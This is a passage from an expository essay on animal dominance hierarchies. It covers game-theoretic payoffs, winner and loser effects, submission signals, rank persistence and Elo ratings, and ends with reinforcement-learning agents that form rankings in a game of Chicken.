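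They suggest that hens can recognise a cycle and act to remove it. This would go further than transitive inference, and they know of no experiment showing that any animal can do it. Winner and loser effects might remove cycles more simply. In a cycle, each hen has beaten one of the others and lost to the other, so the three should be about equally confident and reversals should be common. In a linear trio, one hen has beaten both others and one has lost to both, so a reversal between those two is unlikely. Timing could also contribute, because many reversals happened soon after the hens met, when relationships of every kind were unsettled.

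An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling what each hen sees. Suppose A has beaten B, B has beaten C and C has beaten A, with each fight hidden from the third hen. When they meet again in pairs, none knows that she is part of a cycle. If the cycle breaks up as quickly as it does among hens that watched all three fights, hens do not need to recognise a cycle to break it up.

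## When a ranking saves fights, and why subordinates accept it

A hierarchy can prevent fights only if the animals near the bottom accept it, even though the lowest hen would do better in a flock without one.

### Why the lowest hen gives way

She can choose how to respond when a higher-ranked hen is about to attack her, but not which of the two flocks she is in. With V = 2 and C = 4 as before, yielding gets her 0 and fighting gets her an average of −1, even if the two hens are equally strong.

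A subordinate hen might still change her position by fighting repeatedly. Suppose two hens are equally strong, and the dominant one gives way for good after losing a certain number of fights in a row. Each fight leaves the subordinate worse off by an average of 1 than yielding would. If she succeeds in reversing the ranking, she gets 2 per encounter from then on.

| Losses in a row before the dominant gives way | Fights needed, on average | Average total cost to the challenger | Later encounters needed to recover the cost |
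|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 62 | 62 | 31 |

If the dominant gives up after one defeat, a challenger almost immediately gains more from a revolt than she loses. If the dominant holds out for five defeats, the challenger should expect about 31 injuries, and she has to survive them all to benefit. If the dominant never gives up, fighting never benefits the challenger. A ranking between equals can therefore last if overturning it takes enough fights compared with the number of encounters the pair has left.

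None of this requires the dominant to be stronger. Van Doorn, Hengeveld and Weissing modelled animals that are identical in ability and remember only the result of their latest contest with an opponent. Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016) describe the results in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*. The model has several stable outcomes. In one of them, earlier winners attack and earlier losers yield. In another, the loser of a fight becomes the dominant, which seems absurd but settles later disputes just as well, because both animals still act on the same rule. (With such a short memory, a single upset could reverse the roles. By the arithmetic above, a ranking like this should last only where an injury costs more than everything the pair still has to compete for.)

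In many real pairs the subordinate is probably also the weaker animal, which gives her a further reason to yield. If she would win only 30% of fights, each fight leaves her 2.2 worse off on average. But she has to be fairly sure that she is weaker, because, as Grewal and colleagues point out, an animal that wrongly accepts a low position loses everything it could have won for as long as it goes on yielding. They argue that accurate information is therefore worth a few damaging fights at the start, after which a subordinate can stop checking.

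Two animals could avoid fights without a ranking by taking turns, which Franz, van der Post and colleagues analyse in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*. If each took the whole resource every other time, both would average 1, the same average as under a ranking but with no permanent loser. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) presents one modified version of the game that can lead to open fighting, sharing or dominance. The harm from fighting therefore explains why animals would want some rule, but not why they so often end up with a ranking. Part of the reason may be that a subordinate cannot start taking turns on her own, because insisting on her turn against an opponent that always attacks means a fight.

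### How much an animal has to remember

The rank convention depends on recognising opponents, so Huang and Wu looked for the best ranking in groups whose members can each remember only a few others. An animal in their model can respond differently to each opponent it remembers but must treat all the rest alike.

Even in a perfect linear order, each animal needs to remember only some of the others. A hen near the top can remember the few hens above her and attack any others, while a hen near the bottom can remember the few below her and yield to any others. The middle hen has to remember the most birds, but in a flock of 13 that is only six. If every hen could recognise 27 others, as one hen reportedly did, a strict order could in principle include 56 birds.

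With shorter memories, some pairs must remain unsettled and sometimes fight. Huang and Wu searched by computer through every possible arrangement for groups of five and six in which each animal remembers at most one other. Under the rank convention, it was best for everyone to remember the same animal. That animal becomes a despot, and the others have no ranking among themselves. In a group of five, this settles four of the ten pairs. For a group of seven in which each animal can remember two others, the best arrangement had one animal on top, one at the bottom and five equals in between. Huang and Wu suspect that intermediate memories generally favour three layers like these, although they checked only this case.

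"Best" here means the highest total payoff for the group. Huang and Wu suggest that natural selection could favour such groups in competition with others. This argument is weaker than showing that each animal does best by following the rule, because a hierarchy can raise the group's total while lowering most members' payoffs.

Huang and Wu also rule out a better arrangement by assuming a linear convention. If three of the five animals form a cycle, all ten pairs can be settled with each animal remembering only one other. Huang and Wu acknowledge that they cannot explain why such cycles are rare in nature. Their examples of despotic species include gorillas, and it is hard to believe that a gorilla can remember only one other gorilla. Limits on memory could matter in large groups or in animals that are poor at telling each other apart, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for despotism.

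### What it costs to settle the order

Animals usually have to fight to establish a ranking before it can prevent any fights. Kura and colleagues adapted Dugatkin's model to work out how long they should keep fighting, in one example with winner and loser effects of 0.1. In the model, an animal that retreats loses nothing, but its opponent gains as much as it would from a win. Each animal fights as long as the ratio of its ability to its opponent's is above a threshold, which evolves.

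When two animals meet 20 times, the stable threshold is for an animal to give up once it has lost three more fights than it has won. We calculate from the model's rules that this takes about seven fights on average. If food is scarce, so that what matters is an animal's share relative to its opponent's, it should hold out until it is five fights behind. That would take about 13 fights on average if the pair could keep meeting long enough.

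Once one animal has given up, it retreats every time, and mutual aggression ends. This peace is partly built into the model, because the winner's ability keeps growing whenever the loser retreats. The gap between them can only widen, so the loser never has a reason to try again. Kura and colleagues accept that this continued growth is unrealistic. The peace also depends on a loser effect. If there is only a winner effect, fighting never harms an animal's prospects, and the fights never stop, as in Dugatkin's simulations.

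Hock and Huber (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Models of Winner and Loser Effects*, which used simulations to compare the costs of forming a hierarchy. Strong winner effects with weak loser effects made the group more aggressive, which raised the costs and disrupted the hierarchy once it had formed. Weak winner effects with strong loser effects lowered the costs and made ranks more stable. This makes sense, because an animal that loses confidence drops out of later fights, while one that gains confidence looks for more. Real animals may not have this second combination, though, since Yan and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the two effects were about equally strong on average.

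A ranking reduces a pair's total number of fights only if the pair stays together long enough. Suppose that seven fights settle the relationship and that the pair never fights again. With V = 2 and C = 4, a pair without a ranking fights in a quarter of its encounters, so it would reach seven fights after 28 encounters. Until then, establishing the ranking has caused more fights than it has prevented. The average payoff breaks even at the same point, because seven fights at −1 and 21 peaceful encounters at 1 total 14 per animal, as do 28 encounters at 0.5.

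Hens that eat together every day could reach 28 encounters quickly, but animals in groups with changing membership might not. Transitive inference and winner and loser effects could settle some relationships with few fights or none. The calculation also leaves out that the dominant animal makes up early for what it lost by fighting, while the subordinate never does.

Larger groups have more pairs of animals that must settle their ranks, but each animal may fight less. Kura and colleagues found that animals in groups of four should usually give up sooner than animals in pairs, because a defeat leaves them weaker against three rivals instead of one. They cite an experiment with groups of 6, 12 or 24 unfamiliar pigs, in which aggression fell as group size rose. The evidence from hens is mixed. In one experiment with flocks of 72 to 368 birds, the smallest flocks were the most aggressive, but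 in another with flocks of 15 to 120, the larger flocks were more aggressive.

### Aggression after the order has settled

Fighting does seem to decline as real groups settle. In their review *Submission signals in animal groups*, Reddon, Ruberto and Reader (2021) write that unfamiliar animals are typically aggressive at first and become less so as they form stable relationships. They add that familiar members of an established hierarchy are generally less aggressive towards each other than strangers are.

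This comparison alone cannot show that the ranking made the difference, because animals in a settled group also know each other and may just have grown used to one another. One experiment on young Atlantic salmon partly separates these explanations. Dominant fish directed less aggression at familiar subordinates than at unfamiliar ones, but only if the subordinates signalled submission.

Aggression continues even in settled groups. Lindquist and Chase analysed 14 groups of hens and found that each group averaged about 43 aggressive contacts an hour, very few of which changed who dominated whom.

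In *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018) used existing records from 172 groups of 85 species to study which opponents animals direct such aggression at. For each group they calculated "focus", which measures how strongly the animals concentrate their aggression on opponents a certain number of ranks away, and "position", which measures how far down the ranking that concentration lies. Position is near 0 if animals mostly attack those just below them and near 1 if they mostly attack those far below.

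They then simulated each group with animals that attack everyone below them without preference, adding various amounts of random aggression. If the real group's numbers fell within the range of these simulations, they classed it as following the "downward heuristic". Otherwise, they used the group's position value to determine its pattern.

| Pattern | Preferred targets | Share of groups | Example |
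|---|---|---|---|
| Downward heuristic | Anyone lower-ranked | 77% | Mule deer |
| Close competitors | Those just below | 13% | Monk parakeets |
| Bullying | Those far below | 9% | Vervet monkeys |

One group fit none of the patterns. Neither group size nor captivity consistently explained which pattern a group followed, and groups of the same species could differ.

The 77% is probably an upper limit. Those groups fit the simple rule, but a weak preference for certain targets would be hard to detect, especially in a group with few recorded attacks. Researchers also usually work out ranks from records of who attacks or defeats whom, so some tendency to attack downwards is almost inevitable. The other two patterns are more informative because they require animals to treat some subordinates differently from others.

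Hobson and colleagues tested whether winner and loser effects alone could produce these patterns. They simulated groups of ten animals that each knew only their own record of wins and losses. With realistic effects, at most 2.3% of the simulated groups showed bullying and at most 1.8% showed the close-competitors pattern, far fewer than among the real groups. So animals in some groups probably respond to an opponent's rank, or to something that goes with it. Hobson and colleagues point out that the animals could be responding to a visible signal and need not have worked out the whole order.

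These results are consistent with the claim that hierarchies reduce fighting. Hobson and colleagues measured how animals distribute their aggression, not whether there would be more of it without a ranking, and an attack on a subordinate that yields is not an escalated fight. But the results are evidence against the idea that animals settle their ranks once and then leave each other alone.

It is less clear why a dominant would attack an animal that would yield anyway. Reddon and colleagues suggest that dominants may be reinforcing their status to discourage future challenges. This fits the close-competitors pattern, since the animal just below is often the most likely challenger. It explains bullying less well, because an animal far below poses little threat. Perhaps bullies choose such targets because they are safe to attack, or because others are watching. *Towards the integration of social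 dominance and spatial structure* (Hemelrijk, 2000) describes a tension between two functions that biologists attribute to dominance interactions, winning high rank and reducing aggression. A peck could help a hen keep her rank while adding to the flock's total aggression.

### Giving in without a fight

In the Hawk–Dove game, yielding ends the encounter at once, but a real animal that yields also needs its opponent to stop. It can run away, but this may be impossible if it is slow, has nowhere to hide, or needs to stay with its group. Reddon and colleagues distinguish such avoidance from submission signals, which work by changing what the opponent does. Daffodil cichlids, which live in groups, signal submission more when their territory has fewer shelters to flee to.

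A submission signal can end or prevent a fight because both animals gain from it. The subordinate avoids further attacks, and the dominant gets what it wanted without using more energy or risking an unexpected defeat.

Veiled chameleons and salmon signal submission by turning darker, and their opponents soon attack less. Losers in one species of electric fish produce electric chirps. Male crayfish can submit by taking up the posture of a mating female. Reddon and colleagues report that pairs of crayfish were less aggressive overall when the loser did this, and that the loser was less likely to die. But the crayfish chose whether to signal, so the pairs in which the loser signalled may have differed from the others in some other way.

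An animal could exploit a signal that reliably stops attacks by pretending to submit and then striking when its opponent relaxed. Some submissive postures make this difficult because they put the animal in a poor position to attack. Opponents can also punish a false signal. When experimenters gave veiled chameleons submissive colouring that did not match their behaviour, dominant chameleons attacked them more than they attacked honest signallers.

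Yielding can take a lot of energy, as when a daffodil cichlid more than triples its routine energy use while giving its submissive tail quiver. Self-defence can also look like a signal of submission. A rat that rolls onto its back in front of a dominant rat receives less aggression, but a house mouse that does the same is just as likely to be bitten. The mouse is probably protecting its back and preparing to escape or counterattack.

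### Who is better off

Three different claims about hierarchies are easy to confuse: that they reduce fighting, that they benefit the average member, and that they benefit every member. Huang and Wu's arrangements with V = 2 and C = 4 show how much these claims can differ.

| Group | Encounters that escalate | Average payoff | Members worse off than with no ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 25% | 0.5 | – |
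| Five animals, one despot | 15% | 0.7 | 4 |
| Seven animals, three layers | 12% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Five animals in a strict order | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Having a despot reduces fighting and raises the average payoff, but four of the five animals are worse off. Each of them gets nothing from the quarter of its encounters that are with the despot and 0.5 from the rest, so it averages 0.375. The group's average rises only because the despot averages 2. In a strict order, only the bottom animal is worse off, and the one above it does as well as it would without a ranking.

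A hierarchy can also reduce fighting without benefiting the average member. The payoffs in the table assume that a subordinate that yields loses nothing when a dominant attacks it. In a strict order, the ranking saves the two animals a combined 1 per encounter, a quarter of the payoff lost to an injury. If pecks, chases and stress lower the subordinate's payoff by 1 in an average encounter, they cancel the whole saving, but a count of escalated fights would not show this because no fight escalates.

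Reddon and colleagues write that stable hierarchies are often good for most members because they reduce aggression, and that subordinates can still benefit from belonging to the group. The second point is true of many species, since an animal on its own may be easier prey or have nowhere to breed. But that is a benefit of living in the group rather than outside it. To find out whether the ranking itself benefits a subordinate, we would have to compare her with a member of a similar group that has no ranking or whose members take turns.

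Paper wasps that hold their heads low when a dominant wasp challenges them can avoid eviction, and more submissive daffodil cichlids are less likely to be expelled and may use more of the group's shelters. These animals submit in exchange for staying in the group. If leaving would be disastrous, they may have good reason to submit even when the hierarchy makes them worse off than they would be in the same group without one.

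## How a ranking goes out of date

A subordinate that yields is relying on the result of an old fight. If one of the animals has since grown stronger or weaker and they still remember that result, the ranking can stay wrong for a long time, because no new fight corrects it. If they forget the result, they may have to fight again, but the new fight gives them up-to-date information.

### How long a result lasts

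Bartolomeo, Dugatkin and Chase (1994) found in *Aggressive interactions and inter-contest interval* that the winner effect in pumpkinseed sunfish lasts somewhere between 15 and 60 minutes. They chose at random which fish would win a first fight, then tested the winners after three different intervals.

In many animals, the effects of a single fight last between an hour and four days, according to *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs*. In that experiment, winners and losers still behaved differently after three weeks. Winners took about 21 seconds to start displaying at a new opponent, and losers took about 37. The experimenters allowed for each pig's weight and aggressiveness but did not assign the winners, so other differences between the pigs may explain some of the gap.

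How long winner and loser effects seem to last also depends on the test. Killifish seem to lose them within four days if the test is a fight against an inexperienced opponent. But in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects*, Lan and Hsu (2011) randomly assigned fish a win or a loss, and a month later pairs of earlier losers still took longer to start displaying and attacking than pairs of earlier winners, even though one fish in every pair had fought again the day before. *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?* reports that male mosquitofish that had won or lost responded differently to a larger rival between them and females, and that this difference did not detectably decline over a week.

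The effects of repeated wins or losses can last even longer. *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance* (Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues) describes an experiment in which Amazon mollies that kept winning or losing early in life ended up at the top or bottom of small groups 20 weeks later. It also suggests that the effect of a single result lasts longer in species whose members rarely meet.

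Memory for a particular opponent often lasts for days. Karavanich and Atema (1998), in *Individual recognition and memory in lobster dominance*, found that beaten lobsters backed away at once from the same opponent 24 hours later, and some still did so after one to two weeks apart. Losers that met an unfamiliar dominant lobster fought it and won, so they had not just become timid.

Gherardi and Atema (2005), in *Memory of Social Partners in Hermit Crab Dominance*, let pairs of crabs live together for two days, then isolated them for two, four or six days. After two or four days, the crabs fought less intensely with their old partner than with a stranger. After six days there was no significant difference, but the experimenters tested only four familiar and four unfamiliar pairs at each interval, so the memory may last longer than this. (The half hour that crabs need to learn an opponent comes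 from a separate experiment, which tested them immediately afterwards.)

Other species fall in a similar range. Dehnen and colleagues report that beaten green anoles, a kind of lizard, were less aggressive towards the same opponent after three days but not after ten. Damselfish displayed less at a familiar rival after ten days but not after fifteen, according to *Agonistic Behavior Is Affected by Memory in the Dusky Damselfish Stegastes fuscus*. In rainbow trout, pairs that had met before became more aggressive the longer they had been apart. Pairs of strangers did not become more aggressive after longer isolation, so isolation alone cannot explain the change.

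Forgetting is not necessarily a defect. In the earlier example of strong and weak fish, a fish that has just beaten a random opponent should expect to win 58% of its next fights. If growth and illness later reassign half of the fish to strong or weak at random, it should then expect to win only 54%. An animal that still gave the old win full weight would be too confident.

How long a fight is worth remembering depends on how quickly fighting ability changes. A lobster's ability depends partly on its stage in the moult cycle, and it is soft just after shedding its shell. A subordinate that remembers a defeat for two weeks might still back away from a newly moulted opponent that it could easily beat for the moment.

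### When the animals change and the ranking stays

Barnacle geese provide some of the best evidence that a ranking can outlast the difference that produced it. When two unfamiliar goslings meet, size and weight determine which one dominates. Dehnen and colleagues report that goslings that know each other usually keep their old dominance relationship, which changes only once the difference in size or weight has become very large.

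Biologists call this persistence social inertia. *Social inertia in white-throated sparrows results from recognition of opponents* (Wiley, Steadman and colleagues, 1999) traced it to the birds' memory of individual opponents. Octopuses show something similar over a shorter period. *I Know My Neighbour* reports that they remember an opponent for at least a day, and that dominance reversed only in pairs that did not know each other.

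A ranking can also reverse when strength has not changed. Time's *Pecks in Reverse* describes how two researchers, Smith and Hale, attached wires to the wings of the higher-ranking hen in a pair and put both hens in a pen with one dish of grain. The higher-ranking hen got a shock whenever she tried to eat or peck, and whenever the other hen pecked her. Twelve treatments were enough to reverse each group's order. The shocks presumably did not weaken the top hens much, so the order probably reversed because of what the hens had learned about each other.

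Outside such experiments, researchers often can't tell why a ranking changed. Strauss and Shizuka write that the causes are unclear for most species. For example, Masure and Allee's cockerel BR fell from second place to last place after an eye injury, but he had also spent two weeks away, which is long enough for some animals to forget an opponent.

Support from allies is a better-documented cause of changes in rank. Strauss and Shizuka describe female spotted hyenas that overtook higher-ranking groupmates with the help of a coalition. Losing support can matter as much, at least for young animals. Dehnen and colleagues report that young Bewick's swans are much less likely to win disputes when their parents are absent.

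A female hyena inherits her rank from her mother, regardless of her physical size. The hyena that could call on more supporters usually wins a dispute, even if none of them join in. Her rank can therefore still be accurate after she becomes weaker, but it would be out of date if her supporters had died or changed sides.

Ranks can also change while the relationships between animals stay the same. If the top animal dies, all the others move up one place, which Strauss and Shizuka call passive mobility. In a group where animals rise mainly by outliving those above them, the highest-ranked animals are those that have waited longest. An old, fragile animal can therefore hold the top rank without the ranking having failed.

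High rank can also keep an animal strong, which helps a ranking stay accurate. Dominant rainbow trout hold the best feeding positions and grow faster. Meerkats that become dominant go through another period of growth, and how much they grow depends on how close in size the next-largest subordinate of the same sex is. Vervet monkeys and baboons that join a fight tend to side with the higher-ranking animal. So a lucky first win could turn into a real advantage. Dehnen and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have followed the whole feedback loop. Most of the evidence shows either that size affects rank or that rank affects growth.

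Some feedback loops work in the other direction. An animal that keeps losing food gets hungrier, so the next piece is worth more to it. Among blue-black grassquits, which are small songbirds, males in poor condition were more aggressive over food and more often dominant than males in good condition.

### When a challenge pays

How much weaker must a dominant become before a subordinate should challenge it? Suppose the two compete for a resource worth V in every round, and the subordinate gets nothing if she yields. If she wins one fight, she takes the resource in that round and every later one. If she is defeated, she loses C and goes back to yielding.

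Let d be the weight on the next round, compared with the current one. It could be the chance that the pair meets again. The resource is then worth V + dV + d²V + …, or V/(1 − d) in total. If p is her chance of winning, a challenge breaks even when

pV/(1 − d) = (1 − p)C.

Solving for p gives the challenge threshold, the chance of winning above which she gains by fighting:

p* = C(1 − d) / (V + C(1 − d)).

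With V = 2, C = 4 and d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.4/2.4, or one sixth, so she should challenge even if she expects to lose four times out of five. If the pair will never meet again, d is 0 and the threshold rises to two thirds. A long future together makes yielding physically safer for the dominant, but it also makes a successful revolt much more valuable.

Hunger lowers the threshold by making the resource more valuable. If the resource is worth 3 to the subordinate instead of 2, the threshold falls from 17% to 12%, though a hungry animal may also fight less well. A queue raises the threshold, because a subordinate that waits may get the top place without fighting. If the dominant has a one in twenty chance of disappearing before each new round, waiting is worth about 6.2 and the threshold rises to 22%. This fits theoretical work cited by Strauss and Shizuka, in which queueing weakens selection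 for seeking status and could make subordinates more tolerant of despots.

One win is often not enough, since a dominant may fight back after a defeat. Suppose that the subordinate has to win n fights in a row, one per round, and gets the resource each time she wins. Write U(n) for what she can expect to gain when she still needs n wins. Then

U(n) = p(V + d·U(n − 1)) − (1 − p)C,

where U(0) = V/(1 − d). The threshold is the value of p that makes U(n) zero.

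| Wins in a row needed | Challenge threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 60% |

Being able to try again after a defeat makes no difference to her, because at the threshold another attempt gains her nothing on average. The figure never rises above two thirds, because at that point each fight's own benefit offsets its harm.

A dominant that does not give up its rank after a single defeat is therefore much better protected. If it holds out until it has lost five times, even a subordinate that has become slightly stronger should leave it alone. Primates may not hold out for long. Hickey and Davidsen (2017), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, write that it takes only a few repeated defeats by the same lower-ranking animal to reverse the ranks of a pair.

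### How yielding hides a change

A subordinate who knows her chance of winning can use the threshold to decide whether to fight or yield. Usually she has to estimate that chance, and she learns very little about it if she always yields.

Suppose she would win 10% of fights against a healthy dominant and 50% against a weakened one, and that one win would be enough. She thinks there is one chance in ten that the dominant has weakened. Her expected chance of winning is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%, which is below the 17% threshold, so she yields. If the dominant has weakened, her true chance is 50%, about three times the threshold.

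She learns nothing about whether the dominant is weak from their next meal, because she yields and it takes the food whether it is healthy or weak. By Bayes' theorem, a result that is equally likely in both cases should leave her belief at one in ten. Even after a hundred such meetings, she would have no more reason to challenge the dominant than before.

In lobsters, a settled hierarchy produces many encounters like this. *Assessing the Welfare of Spiny Lobsters and True Lobsters in Aquaria* describes them as simple approach and retreat, with subordinates generally avoiding dominants. Dehnen and colleagues add that in many species subordinates submit without provocation. The dominant then does not have to threaten them, and a threat might have revealed its condition.

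The subordinate needs evidence from somewhere else. If she sees the dominant limp or lose to a third animal, she might raise her estimate of the probability that it has weakened from one in ten to one in four. Her expected chance of winning then rises to 20%, which makes a challenge worthwhile. Fairly weak evidence can be enough if she was already close to the threshold for challenging.

Whether animals use such news depends on what they keep track of. Strauss and Shizuka list possibilities including memory of one's own history with each opponent and attention to signs of competitive ability. An animal that attends to current signs should react as soon as a dominant opponent starts to limp, while one that relies only on its own history with that opponent should keep yielding. Golden-crowned sparrows ignored a flockmate's enhanced plumage. If they also ignored real signs of weakness, the birds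 that know a weakened dominant best would be the least likely to challenge it.

Forgetting can help correct an outdated ranking. If two hermit crabs no longer recognise each other after a week apart, they may fight again, and the dominant crab may lose if it has weakened. Animals that live together do not get this correction, because each time the subordinate gives way, the encounter may refresh the memory of who usually wins.

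### Slow and fast updating

Elo ratings make it easier to see what is at stake in how quickly a ranking responds to new results. The system comes from chess, and biologists began using it for animals in the early 2000s. Each animal has a rating that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. In the standard version, an animal rated D points below its opponent has a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

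This is the same S-shaped curve as in Bonabeau's model, with different units. A 300-point deficit gives a 15% chance of winning, and a 250-point deficit gives 19%. With V = 2, C = 4, d = 0.9 and one win needed, the challenge threshold of one sixth corresponds to a deficit of 280 points. On average, a subordinate loses about 0.4 by challenging from 300 points behind and gains 0.6 from 250 points behind. Narrowing the deficit from 300 to 250 points is therefore enough to make a challenge worthwhile.

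This illustration assumes that the ratings correctly predict who would win an escalated fight, whereas ratings for real animals often come from pecks and retreats. But it shows that a ranking can stop being worth accepting well before anyone changes places. The subordinate in the example would still lose four fights out of five.

After each contest, the winner gains K × (1 − its expected chance of winning) rating points, and the loser loses the same number. The constant K sets how quickly ratings change. A higher K replaces old ratings sooner but gives more weight to each lucky win.

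Suppose two animals are rated 300 points apart but have become equally strong, and they fight repeatedly. Suppose another pair is correctly rated 50 points apart, so the weaker animal wins 43% of fights.

| K | Average number of fights to shrink the outdated 300-point gap to 100 | Upsets in a row that overturn the correct 50-point lead | Chance of those upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 20 | 3 | 8% |
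| 100 | about 4 | 1 | 43% |

With K = 100, the ratings catch up with a real change five times as fast, but nearly half the fights between the close pair would leave the wrong animal ranked higher. A high K suits young fish that grow at different rates, and a low K suits adults whose strength hardly changes from month to month.

No choice of K helps if the animals never fight. Counting each retreat as a win for the dominant can even make things worse. Starting from a 300-point gap with K = 20, another 20 retreats would widen the gap to nearly 400 points and lower the subordinate's predicted chance of winning from 15% to 9%. The dominant would look more secure, although the retreats provide no new evidence of its strength. Dehnen and colleagues mention the partial remedy of using different values of K for different kinds of interaction. Retreats could then count for less than fights.

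A similar problem can arise even when every contest is a real fight. In Hickey and Davidsen's model, the loser of each fight hands a fixed fraction of its status to the winner. For some settings, one individual eventually holds nearly all the status, but this can take so long that the society looks stable in the meantime. A long period without visible change is therefore weak evidence that a hierarchy has settled permanently.

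Biologists face the same trade-off when they look for changes in rank. If they check rarely, they miss real changes, but if they check often, they can mistake a few odd results for a change in rank. Strauss and Shizuka point out that checking an animal's rank every month for a year can reveal at most 11 changes, while checking every day can reveal 364. Strauss and Shizuka advise against updating ranks after every interaction by default, which is how researchers usually use Elo ratings. One way to choose the interval is to test how far ahead an existing order still predicts who wins.

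Even a large data set may not show whether animals are really changing rank. Grethen, Gomez and Toscano used Elo ratings to rank 418 laying hens in groups of 20 and about 120, before and after the birds matured. Hens are supposed to keep stable ranks in unchanged groups, but the ratings were unexpectedly uncertain and unstable, even though the researchers seemed to have enough observations. The hens may really have been changing places, or the ratings may have shifted by chance. Strauss and Shizuka explain that these are hard to tell apart because two animals' results should become less consistent when they are changing places, but too few observations can produce the same pattern.

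## Hierarchies in experiments with artificial agents

Unlike researchers who watch hens, experimenters who work with artificial agents can decide how strong each agent is and what it can perceive, and can start hundreds of new groups.

### Six agents playing Chicken

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six equally able agents to play Chicken, a version of the Hawk–Dove game. The payoffs to the agent named on the left are:

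| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Dove | −2 | 0 |

When two hawks meet, each loses 10, so a fight has no winner. Two doves get nothing, while a hawk and a dove get 3 between them.

In each round, the program pairs the agents at random. Each agent sees only which opponent it is facing, then plays hawk or dove. Earlier rounds affect its choice only through its neural network, a set of adjustable numbers that turns the opponent's identity into a chance of playing hawk. After every 512 rounds, during which each pair meets about 100 times, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the networks to make actions that earned more than expected more likely.

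Small chance differences in how often two agents play hawk are enough to produce a dominance relationship. Suppose agent B happens to play hawk against A 45% of the time. A then averages 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.75 by playing hawk and −0.9 by playing dove, so it learns to play dove. If B played hawk only 30% of the time, A would average 0.5 as a hawk and −0.6 as a dove, so it would learn to play hawk. The two choices are equally good for A when B plays hawk 5/13 of the time, or about 38%. If B starts slightly above that rate and A slightly below it, A learns to play dove, which further raises B's payoff from playing hawk.

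Rachum and colleagues count a pair as having a dominance relationship if one agent's rate of playing hawk against the other is more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's rate against it. Every pair developed one in the four groups they describe in detail. An agent that dominates three of its five opponents should play hawk about 60% of the time overall, and the agents did settle at roughly evenly spaced levels of aggression.

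A ranking raises the average payoff considerably in this game. If every agent played hawk 5/13 of the time, they would average −0.77 per round, whereas in a strict order they average 1.5. Only the bottom agent does worse with a ranking. It gets −2 every time, while the agent above it averages −0.6. The bottom agent still wouldn't gain by playing hawk, because its five opponents always attack and it would get −10.

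Taking turns would also give every pair an average of 1.5, and no agent would permanently lose out. But these agents could not have learned to take turns, because nothing they observe indicates whose turn it is. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn a ranking without anyone programming it in, but it does not show that they prefer a ranking to a fairer arrangement.

### Why so few cycles

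Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible sets of dominance relationships. Only 720 of these (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) are linear. If coin tosses had decided which agent dominated in each pair, about 2% of groups would have had linear hierarchies, or about seven of the 300 that Rachum and colleagues trained.

The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, of which 231 (93%) were linear and 17 contained cycles. These figures count each hierarchy once, however many groups reached it, so the share of groups with linear hierarchies could be a little different, but it must be at least 77% (231 of 300).

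Which agent ended up on top seems to have been pure chance. No single rank order appeared in more than three groups. Random draws from the 720 possible linear orders would give about 234 different orders across 283 groups, and 231 were observed.

The linearity of the orders is less obvious, since if each pair relies only on its own history, linear orders should be no more common than if coin tosses decided which agent dominates. The orders are probably linear because each agent uses one network for all its opponents. An adjustment that makes an agent more aggressive towards opponent B can also make it slightly more aggressive towards opponent C, much as a winner effect would. An experimenter could test this by giving each agent a separate network for every opponent. If the explanation is right, the share of linear hierarchies should fall to about 2%.

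Agents also need to recognize their opponents to form a hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identity with a random one in some rounds, training ten groups at each of 11 replacement rates from 0% to 100%. Dominance relationships were weaker when identities were replaced more often. Since nothing else differed between the groups, this is good evidence that recognition causes the hierarchy in this game.

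Some order could remain even if the agents could not recognize one another. With these payoffs, two agents could always play hawk and the other four always play dove, and none of them would gain by switching. The hawk would then always win in eight of the 15 pairs, but the two hawks would fight whenever they met, and the four doves would have no ranking among themselves.

Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with mice. In both 20 groups of 12 male mice and 30 groups of 12 agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. This is weak evidence that the two hierarchies form in the same way, because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the closest match. Most processes that produce a nearly linear order would also give this pattern, since an individual in the middle has close rivals both above and below it.

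### Passing a ranking on

In another experiment, Rachum and colleagues moved trained agents into a group of untrained ones. Each untrained agent took the identity of an agent from the old group, so the trained agents treated it exactly as they had treated that agent. The researchers then trained the new agents and checked whether the relationships among them matched those among the agents they had replaced.

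With two trained agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Four newcomers form six pairs, so 80% is about five of the six.

The trained agents could not teach this directly, because each had learned only how to treat its own opponents, not how those opponents should treat one another. But suppose that the trained agents were second and fourth in the old order. Both yield to the newcomer in first place, and both attack the two at the bottom. The second-ranked agent attacks the newcomer in third place, while the fourth-ranked agent yields to it. If newcomers apply what they learn from the trained agents to each other, they will fall into the old order, except that nothing will distinguish the bottom two.

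At least one of the two trained agents will rank between two randomly chosen newcomers half the time. If newcomers always got those pairs right and ordered the rest at random, the average match would be 75% and the median five out of six pairs. The observed result is about what we would expect if newcomers learned their place only from how the trained agents treated them.

A ranking can therefore outlast most of the agents that created it. Rachum and colleagues suggest that it could pass through an indefinite series of groups. Errors would probably build up, though. If each transfer preserved about 80% of the relationships and mistakes were independent, about 68% would match the original after two transfers and about 54% after five, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

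### What the game leaves out

All of these agents were equally able, so rank could not predict who would win an all-out fight. The experiment tests whether agents can learn a convention about who yields, not whether they can build an accurate record of strength.

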